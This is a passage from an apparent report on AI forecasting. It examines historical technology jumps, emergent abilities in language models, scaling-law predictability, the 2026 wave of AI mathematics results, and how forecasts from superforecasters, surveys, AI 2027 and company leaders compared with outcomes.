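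The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in June 1919, shows how the calculation works. The plane averaged 106 knots, while the fastest ocean liner had averaged about 26, a record set in 1909. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts the jump at 351 years. Ten years had passed since the liner's record, so the fourfold increase equalled about 361 years of earlier progress, which implies that speeds had been growing by about 0.4% a year. But between 1884 and 1909 the liner record rose faster, from 18.6 knots to 26, or about 1.3% a year. At that rate the flight was about 95 years ahead of schedule, just short of a large jump.

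Planes themselves had improved gradually. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best liner of 1909, but it could not go far. Planes then became faster and flew further until one could cross the ocean, and the transatlantic speed record jumped because it reflected sixteen years of gains all at once. Someone who had plotted the speed and range of planes separately could have seen this jump coming.

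Other jumps depend on what people measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds a jump of about 7,000 years in explosive power per kilogram, but no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, building one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, and a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. (The comparison is rough, because the second figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.)

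Whether a result counts as a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The SS Great Eastern, a giant steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. METR's time horizons could turn out to follow either curve, so a new result might look like a jump on one and be on schedule on the other.

### The dispute over the base rate

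Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. That share is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose cases that looked likely to contain jumps. The group calls its results a loose upper bound.

A forecaster later tried to avoid this problem by going through 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. The forecaster judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had shown a big jump, and guessed that a third of those, or 8% of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. For AI the forecaster raised the estimate to 30%, partly because GPT-3 might have been a jump, but admitted having no principled basis for the adjustment.

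A researcher from the AI Impacts study replied that the 32% is the share of strong candidates that passed a full investigation, while the 24% is the share of ordinary technologies that look like strong candidates. AI Impacts had investigated seven of the technologies that the forecaster considered plausible big jumps, and had confirmed three. Applying that fraction to the 24% gives about 10%, which is close to the forecaster's guess, although seven cases are too few for a reliable estimate. It is also unclear whether AI should count as one technology. This matters because a field with hundreds of techniques is more likely to have a jump than any single technique is.

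Another critic doubted that the exercise was useful at all, because with enough hindsight almost any development looks continuous on some graph that hardly anyone was watching at the time. European ships improved gradually, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs. ChatGPT was similarly sudden for people who had never used OpenAI's API.

AI Impacts also looked at two trends in AI, and found no jump of more than ten years in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a major competition in 2012. But ten years is a very high threshold for a field that moves this fast. At METR's recent doubling time of about 131 days, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by about 250 million. An overnight rise from one hour to seven would astonish everyone in the field, yet it would count as a jump of only one year.

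Some people argue that AGI is more likely to arrive with a jump than other technologies were. One argument is that a machine can fully replace a person only once it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. A self-driving car that is safe on every road might be much better than human drivers at noticing cyclists, so cyclists' safety could jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts answers that one kind of system often replaces another without a large jump, and that people usually start using a new technology before it can do the whole job. The group considers the question open, but none of the arguments it reviewed persuaded it that a jump is more likely for AGI than for technology in general.

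### Emergent abilities

The debate about jumps in AI has mostly been about language models. A model's loss falls smoothly as companies use more computing power, but its score on a particular test can stay near zero and then rise quickly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One of its examples is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models almost never got it right until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, refers to a list of 137 such abilities.

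Another example is Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when it saw one worked example, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times as much computing. When an AI system fails at a task, researchers can easily conclude that it needs a new approach even if more scale would be enough.

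A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent. If the model scores a point only when every step is right, then:

chance of success = pᴸ

The table shows what happens when a model's error rate per step keeps halving.

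| Accuracy per step | Success on a 20-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 97.5% | 60% | 8% |

A researcher who looked only at the 100-step task would see three models fail and a fourth begin to succeed, although each model improved on the previous one by the same proportion. Small tests make progress look even more sudden because they can miss rare successes. A model with a 1% chance of completing each 20-step task will probably score zero on a test of 50 such tasks.

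Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation with GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. Many of the claimed jumps came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and they found that more than 92% of the jumps claimed there were measured with one of two all-or-nothing scores.

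This shows that an apparent jump can come from smooth improvement. Strict scoring is still reasonable, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing too. One wrong line can stop a program from running, and one false step can invalidate a proof. An employer who needs the whole task done will see AI go from useless to useful fairly quickly, even if the accuracy of each step has been rising steadily for years.

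The scoring method doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and objected that some abilities emerge on multiple-choice tests, where the model has only one answer to give. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing, and that LaMDA's jumps on such tests disappeared when they gave credit for the probability it assigned to the right answer. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a different result from the same kind of check on two large collections of exam questions. Even on the smoother scores, performance began to improve only after a model's loss had fallen below a certain level.

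### Jumps that depend on luck

Chance during training can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers. They repeated the training with hundreds of different random seeds, which set a model's starting point and the order of its training data, and tested the models on numbers longer than any in that data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add long numbers and one that had not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

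Most researchers train only one model at each size, so chance can make a skill seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a small model has a 20% chance of learning a skill, a medium one 40% and a large one 60%. There is a 29% chance that only the large model learns it. The skill will then seem to need a large model, even though about one small model in five would learn it.

The two groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues measured loss, so strict scoring can't explain the gap between them. Highly successful models also appeared abruptly once the network had three layers, which shows a real threshold. The team found two groups again when they partly reset a language model with half a billion parameters in 80 different ways and retrained it on exam questions, but these groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the right format. Nobody can afford to train a frontier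 model hundreds of times, so it is unclear how much luck matters for the abilities AGI forecasters care about.

### Predicting an ability before training

Forecasters need to know whether a jump can be predicted more than how sharp it is, and the record on this is mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores were noisy, stayed flat, got worse, went up and down, or shot up suddenly. Small details could change the pattern. Scores on a test of common sense rose smoothly in one set of experiments but went up and down in another that gave models fewer answers to choose from.

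Poorly tuned experiments cause some of this trouble. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with as few as 4 million parameters. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each model size, but got an accurate one when they tried 256. That law was for loss, though, and they warn that small errors compound when it is extended to much larger models. For scores on particular tasks, they note that better metrics remove only some of the irregularity.

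Later training adds more uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments, accuracy often follows a simple curve as computing grows. But released models that used similar amounts of computing can differ widely, because training methods such as human feedback bring out latent abilities in some of them.

The best recent result deals with the hardest case, in which every small model scores near zero and there is no trend to extend. In November 2026 van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, showed that hints can reveal progress on such tests. They gave models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence their answers, and varied the amount of help. Accuracy rose smoothly with the help, and a larger model needed less of it. In simplified form, their law is:

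accuracy = σ(aC + bH + c)

C is the logarithm of the amount of computing used in training, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers estimate a, b and c from small models that were given hints. To predict how a large model will perform without help, they enter its value of C and set H to zero.

They used only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations to predict how a model trained with a thousand times as many would score on a set of school mathematics problems. Their prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while a standard scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low. Across all the models and tests they report, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

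So at least some abilities that seem to come from nowhere are predictable. But the researchers made these predictions about models that already existed, and the method needs correct solutions to take hints from, so it can't be used on a problem that nobody has solved. It could perhaps help with the judgment tasks on which AI still does badly, if experts can agree on good answers. The method estimates how much computing power an ability needs, but a forecaster still has to work out when a company will have that much.

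### A few large ideas or many small ones

AI's training methods might improve in jumps even if test scores don't. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements were responsible.

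Researchers started with a small modern model, changed one part of its design or training at a time, and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together gave only 7.9, apparently because some of their effects overlapped.

The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and GPT models use. This advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the computing levels of 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. A factor of 352 came from transformers, 3.7 from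 a better balance between model size and training data, and about 2.6 from everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the two largest changes make up ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360), or 88%, of the total gain.

This partly supports the breakthrough view, since a single idea accounted for most of the gain. But the gain arrived gradually. Companies needed years to build computers that could make full use of transformers, and in the meantime the benefit of one idea looked like a steady trend in algorithms. A forecaster in 2017 who tested transformers only on small models would have greatly underestimated them. The exact shares are uncertain, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by 2023 standards, and because the total of 3,360 is well short of 22,000.

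*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), a study of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, also attributes most of the best models' performance, 80 to 90%, to the computing used in training. The best late model used about 5,000 times as much computing as the best early one, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry was equivalent to a further 7.5-fold increase. However, even after allowing for the developer and release date, a model near the top of the efficiency range used its computing 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. A single release can therefore look like a jump, or a disappointment, when the industry's pace hasn't changed.

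If computing is the main driver of AI progress, a large jump would usually need a sudden increase in spending, and spending can rise only so much at once. When the biggest AI projects cost about $100 million, even a secret trillion-dollar project would have been less than four years ahead of the trend in training compute. But the study's data end before most reasoning models came out and cover only the computing used in training, so they offer little evidence about how much a model gains from thinking for longer, which has mattered much more since.

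### The mathematics of 2026

The most dramatic candidate for a jump is recent progress in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post by the blogger djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before the post, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for one year was four.

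By AI Impacts' method, this is a sizable jump. At most 31 of the problems were solved in the 34 years to 2025, or about 0.9 a year. At that rate, 32 would take about 35 years, but they took only half a year, so the jump is more than 34 years. At the rate of the best earlier year, 32 problems would take eight years, which makes the jump seven and a half years.

AI's mathematical ability may have leapt, or it may have risen steadily and crossed a threshold. A threshold effect is likely because the list contained only problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve. While AI was weaker than the best mathematicians, it could improve a great deal without solving any of them. Once it was strong enough, many became solvable at around the same time. Similarly, planes had been getting faster for sixteen years before they could beat the Atlantic record. The count also gives no credit for partial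 proofs.

Other measures fit this explanation better than a leap. METR estimated that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, whereas problems on the list were solved at 16 times the rate of the best earlier year. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard certain calculations are, on 23 November 2026. If a secret breakthrough at one company had caused the wave, it should have left rivals behind. Two proofs so close together are more likely if the leading models had all reached about the same level, although one company may have hurried after hearing what the other had.

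The third explanation is effort. A company can run a model on the same problem many times, and proof-checking software such as Lean can pick out a correct answer without anyone reading the failed attempts. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP have Lean versions. The table gives the chance of proving a theorem that takes 500 steps, assuming every step must be right and mistakes are independent.

| Accuracy per step | One attempt | 100 attempts |
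|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 48% |
| 99.5% | 8% | Over 99.9% |

A hundred attempts are almost certainly a waste of money at 98% accuracy but a good bet at 99%. So effort becomes worthwhile quite suddenly once a model is nearly good enough, which gives companies a reason to spend much more on it. In practice, though, attempts are not independent, and a model that lacks a crucial idea may miss it every time.

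Some evidence suggests that greater effort explains only part of the improvement. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that newer models improved on benchmarks mostly by solving harder tasks that earlier models never solved and by succeeding more consistently, and less by using fewer tokens. Djbinder's count supports the same conclusion. Searching through huge numbers of cases is an obvious way to find counterexamples, so if the AI results came mainly from brute effort, they should include many counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

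To separate ability from effort, someone would have to give a model from early 2026 the same problems, tools and budget as the newer ones. Without that comparison, the most likely explanation is that AI improved quickly but fairly continuously until it surpassed the best mathematicians on many problems, and that companies then spent heavily on the problems it could now solve. The pace can't last, because at 32 problems every six months AI would solve the other 68 in little more than a year, and those are probably harder.

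### Jumps and changes of pace

In other technologies, jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. A new superconductor in 1987 worked at a temperature 140 years ahead of the trend. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterward it rose by 5.7, according to AI Impacts. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles an hour each year before a jet called the Fairey Delta 2 broke it in 1956, and by 129 each year afterward.

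The best-established sudden changes in AI are also changes in the rate of progress. Epoch's capabilities index began to rise nearly twice as fast in 2024, METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2023, and Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up again in late 2025. Neither the index nor the time horizon has jumped several years ahead of its trend. Sudden gains in usefulness also occur on tasks that require every step to be right, but their size depends on the task and on how strictly people score it. The clearest evidence of a sudden jump in underlying ability comes from very small models.

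A change of pace is harder to see than a jump but can cause larger forecasting errors. If a new model is one year ahead of the trend and progress then continues at the old rate, a forecast based on the old trend stays one year behind. If the pace doubles instead, the forecast falls another year behind every year, so after five years it is five years behind.

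## How well past forecasts of AI progress have done

Some of the predicted dates for AGI have passed without it, and the rest are still open. Past forecasts can therefore be judged only on those missed dates and on predictions about nearer things, such as test scores, company revenue and mathematics prizes. For decades the best-known forecasters overestimated AI progress. Since about 2021 most have underestimated its progress on tests and in mathematics, while some prominent people have still overestimated progress in robots and self-driving cars, and AI's effect on jobs.

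### Early optimism

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted with Allen Newell in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

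Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for their 2012 study *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. Over a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after the time of their prediction. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* reports that a 2012 study found experts no more accurate than the public. That slightly overstates Armstrong and Sotala's result, because many of the predicted dates had not passed by 2012, so nobody could score those predictions.

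Alexander describes a similar pattern called Platt's law, after Charles Platt, who noticed that people always seem to predict transformative AI in about 30 years. That is soon enough to interest an audience, but the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

AI researchers did better on the narrower milestones that AI Impacts asked about in 2016. When Alexander checked their median dates in 2023, six milestones had come early and six were late. Only one error, on the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range that the researchers had been 90% sure of. Most of the early milestones involved language or code, such as transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. Four of the six late ones involved video games or folding laundry. Some of the games may be late only because no leading lab has tried them, whereas AI Impacts had asked what labs could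 do if they chose to.

### Steinhardt's contest

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters at the company Hypermind predicted AI's scores on two hard benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, both described in Planned Obsolescence. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects. Guessing earns about 25%, and GPT-3 had scored 44%. MATH has problems from contests for the best US high-school students, and the best model had scored about 7% when it came out in January 2021. The researchers who created MATH wrote that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale.

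The superforecasters expected the best model to score 57% on MMLU by June 2022, and it scored 68%. On MATH they expected about 13%, a gain of 6 points, and thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%, a gain of 43 points.

Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, although he thought he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. In mid-2022 he made new forecasts for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were close to the middle of what he expected. Two results are too few to show that he had become well calibrated, but he clearly had not repeated his earlier mistake of expecting too little progress.

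### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the design. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other risks. In four stages over four months, they refined their forecasts in teams and wrote down their reasons. The organizers gave prizes for good explanations. They could not wait decades to reward accuracy on the long-range questions, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

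The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. QuALITY tests how well a model understands long texts.

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
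| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. All four results depended on the same language models getting better, so each group may have made one mistake rather than four. The experts' smaller error may also come from very few people. Hadshar counts only five to nine AI specialists on the tournament's AGI questions.

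Across all 38 questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the trivial methods of assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend.

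The participants were too optimistic about some technologies, so they were not just skeptical of anything new. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and climate experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

According to Planned Obsolescence, both groups thought the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million, while the post's author expected a run costing over $1 billion by 2025.

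### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasters had seen ChatGPT, and some had learned from it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. The survey was run by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, and most respondents found it through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for several benchmarks were close to the actual results.

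The LEAP panel's forecasts did worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares the panel's forecasts, including his own, with what happened. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, Cybench tests computer security and OSWorld tests ordinary computer use.

| What people forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
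|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most LEAP panelists | 4% | 5.7% |
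| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd, higher than most of LEAP | 32% | 94% by September |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts' median | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Todd's August 2025 forecast for FrontierMath was lower than the AI Digest group's, which was made months earlier and for a date a year sooner. Most of the LEAP panel's forecasts were lower still. People who expected AGI soon and followed AI closely predicted this benchmark better than a panel chosen for its expertise. They were much worse at predicting public opinion, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

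LEAP's horizon forecast looked too low almost immediately. The panelists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The longest published 80% horizon was 1.5 hours until 8 May, when METR published one of 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implied a doubling from 1.5 hours about every seven months. METR's 50% horizon had recently been doubling about every 131 days. At that pace, the 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 5.8 by the end of the year, close to the 6 hours Todd had predicted.

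The experts also gave 2030 as the median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. At the recent pace, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to eight by about March 2027.

AI companies' revenue grew faster than even the optimists expected. Many of the AI Digest's respondents expected the companies' revenue rate to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Epoch AI notes that the AI Digest had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an old number for OpenAI. Tripling from the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

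### The Millennium Prize problem

Among forecasts that can be clearly checked, the largest error was in mathematics. According to Todd, the median forecast in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey was that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's models solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, about singularities in the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published similar results at almost the same time.

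The forecast the researchers had made less than two years before was off by 28 years. In the 2023 survey, the median for such a problem was 27 years away, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Between the two surveys, the date for this milestone moved about four years later, which was the wrong direction, while the date for HLMI moved five years earlier.

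The two dates do not fit together well either. In 2024 the median forecast for HLMI was 2042, twelve years before the mathematics milestone. Respondents probably gave the milestone a later date because solving a Millennium Prize problem sounded harder than doing every task. An AI could in principle do all of a mathematician's work better than any person and still fail on the hardest problems, but those problems would have to be extraordinarily hard to remain unsolved after twelve years of research done entirely by machines.

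LEAP's members were more open to the idea but disagreed widely. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving such a problem by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing it by December 2027. He had assumed there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict this progress, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast pure fantasy.

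### How "AI 2027" has done

The AI Futures Project included dozens of specific predictions in its 2025 scenario so that people could check them. In February 2026, the group graded its own predictions about 2025. It compared the pace of progress on each quantity with the pace in the scenario and found that, overall, progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

The figure depends on how the group averaged. Seven of the 15 graded numbers were about computing power, which had apparently stayed closer to schedule than the rest. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average by category because it considers AI's abilities a better guide than the size of its data centers. Since the group was grading its own forecast, it is somewhat reassuring that it preferred the method that made the forecast look worse.

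AI 2027's clearest overestimate was for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that OpenAI later stopped reporting. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives the forecast as 85% by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. The AI Digest group's forecast for the same test was also too high. Both may have been unlucky in their choice of test, since some of its problems were faulty.

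The group had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, because METR had not yet published a study in which AI slowed them down. The AI Futures Project says this arguably makes the grade too harsh, since AI's effect on programmers' speed may have improved as much as predicted during 2025, but from a lower starting point.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. The scenario placed the takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, in 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 80%, from about mid-2027 to the fall of 2028. These dates assume that the ratio of actual to predicted pace stays constant, but it had already changed within six months.

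Even this scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. It also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the group estimated the real gap in early 2026 at no more than two months.

The scenario's descriptions of 2025 mostly held up. It had personal assistants struggling to find users while coding agents changed programmers' work, and both happened. Kokotajlo had done something similar before. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year account of the future called *What 2026 Looks Like*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that it read like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. (Alexander, who writes that blog, also worked on *AI 2027*.)

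### Company leaders and other public forecasters

Company leaders' forecasts look terrible or quite good, depending on who scores them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracked 11 of the loudest public predictions about AI, and by September five had answers. One was right, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. Four were wrong:

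- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who assumed their six-month promises would take six to eighteen months would have done well. Amodei's prediction about code fits this rule, at least at his own company, Anthropic. According to Observer, the head of its Claude Code said in January 2026 that AI was writing practically all of the company's code. Whether Altman's prediction came true is partly a matter of interpretation, because coding agents were selling very well by the fall of 2025 but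 shopping agents were not. Musk's and Hinton's predictions can't be defended as slightly early or as open to interpretation.

In January 2026, Amodei said AI would be doing most software engineering end to end in six to twelve months, so by January 2027 at the latest. In October, OpenAI's agents were completing just under half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received, so this milestone will probably come late too.

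Other published forecasters fall in between. Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts since 2018, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. A forum scorecard, *Situational Awareness* (2026), grades the eight major predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, which predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, four as still open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

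### Where people expected too much

Forecasters have most often been too optimistic about AI in the physical world. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021. In 2022 they expected this in 2027, so the expected wait had shrunk by only half a year in six years.

Self-driving cars have taken longer to arrive than some forecasts predicted. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in some cities, but Observer reports that it has been paying delivery drivers to close doors that passengers leave open. A car that can handle a typical journey in a demonstration may not be ready for commercial service, which requires it to handle nearly every journey, including what happens after the passenger gets out.

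Some predictions about jobs, mostly from prominent individuals, have also gone beyond the evidence. Todd notes that most forecasters did not expect large effects on employment or economic output by now, and that there have been none. Observer points to recent US graduates, whose unemployment rate was 5.7% in late 2025, compared with 4.4% overall. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that many economists blame high interest rates for graduates' difficulties and suspect that companies which blamed AI for layoffs were covering for bad management.

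Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expect AI to cut employment by 0.7% over three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. The next few years should provide a clearer test of such forecasts.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

One reason Todd gives for his own errors is that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the old rate, so many of his forecasts were halfway between the two. LEAP's horizon forecast looks similar, because it implied a pace much closer to METR's average since 2019 than to the recent pace.

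A forecast midway between a fast trend and a slow one is reasonable when both are plausible. But a forecaster who takes the midpoint on every question will be too low on nearly all of them if the fast trend continues and too high if it doesn't, so ten misses in the same direction may come from a single wrong judgment.

He also wrongly assumed that percentage scores rise in a straight line. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 20%. A common way to do this is to track the odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The table shows a model that starts at 2% and doubles its odds at every step, next to a straight line through its first two scores.

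| Step | Odds double | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 5 | 40% | 12% |
| 8 | 84% | 18% |

This explains only part of the error in Steinhardt's contest, because the superforecasters' prediction was far too low even on the better scale. They expected accuracy on MATH to rise from 7% to 13%, which would have roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. It rose to 50%, which multiplied the odds by about 13, or nearly four doublings.

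Discussion can also make forecasts less accurate. Hadshar reports that during the 2022 tournament the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the AI specialists' dates spread out by 35%. According to a commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post, the experts began with much higher estimates of the cost of training runs than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion. The higher estimates now look better. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year, or $180 million, the top of the final range of forecasts, about every 16 hours.

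Another commenter suspected that superforecasters defer to one another. Deferring is probably sensible on most subjects, given how much the tournament's medians improved on individual forecasts, but it fails when the whole group lacks the same piece of information. Reciprocal scoring may make this worse on long-range questions, because it gives a forecaster with an unusual view a reason to guess what the others will say.

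One bad input can ruin a careful model. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when companies could afford the computing power to train transformative AI, and her median was 2050. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review by Alexander, who found that she was close on spending and the price of computing but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they actually improved by 200%. Over five years, the first rate compounds to about a fourfold gain and the second to about a 240-fold gain. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040.

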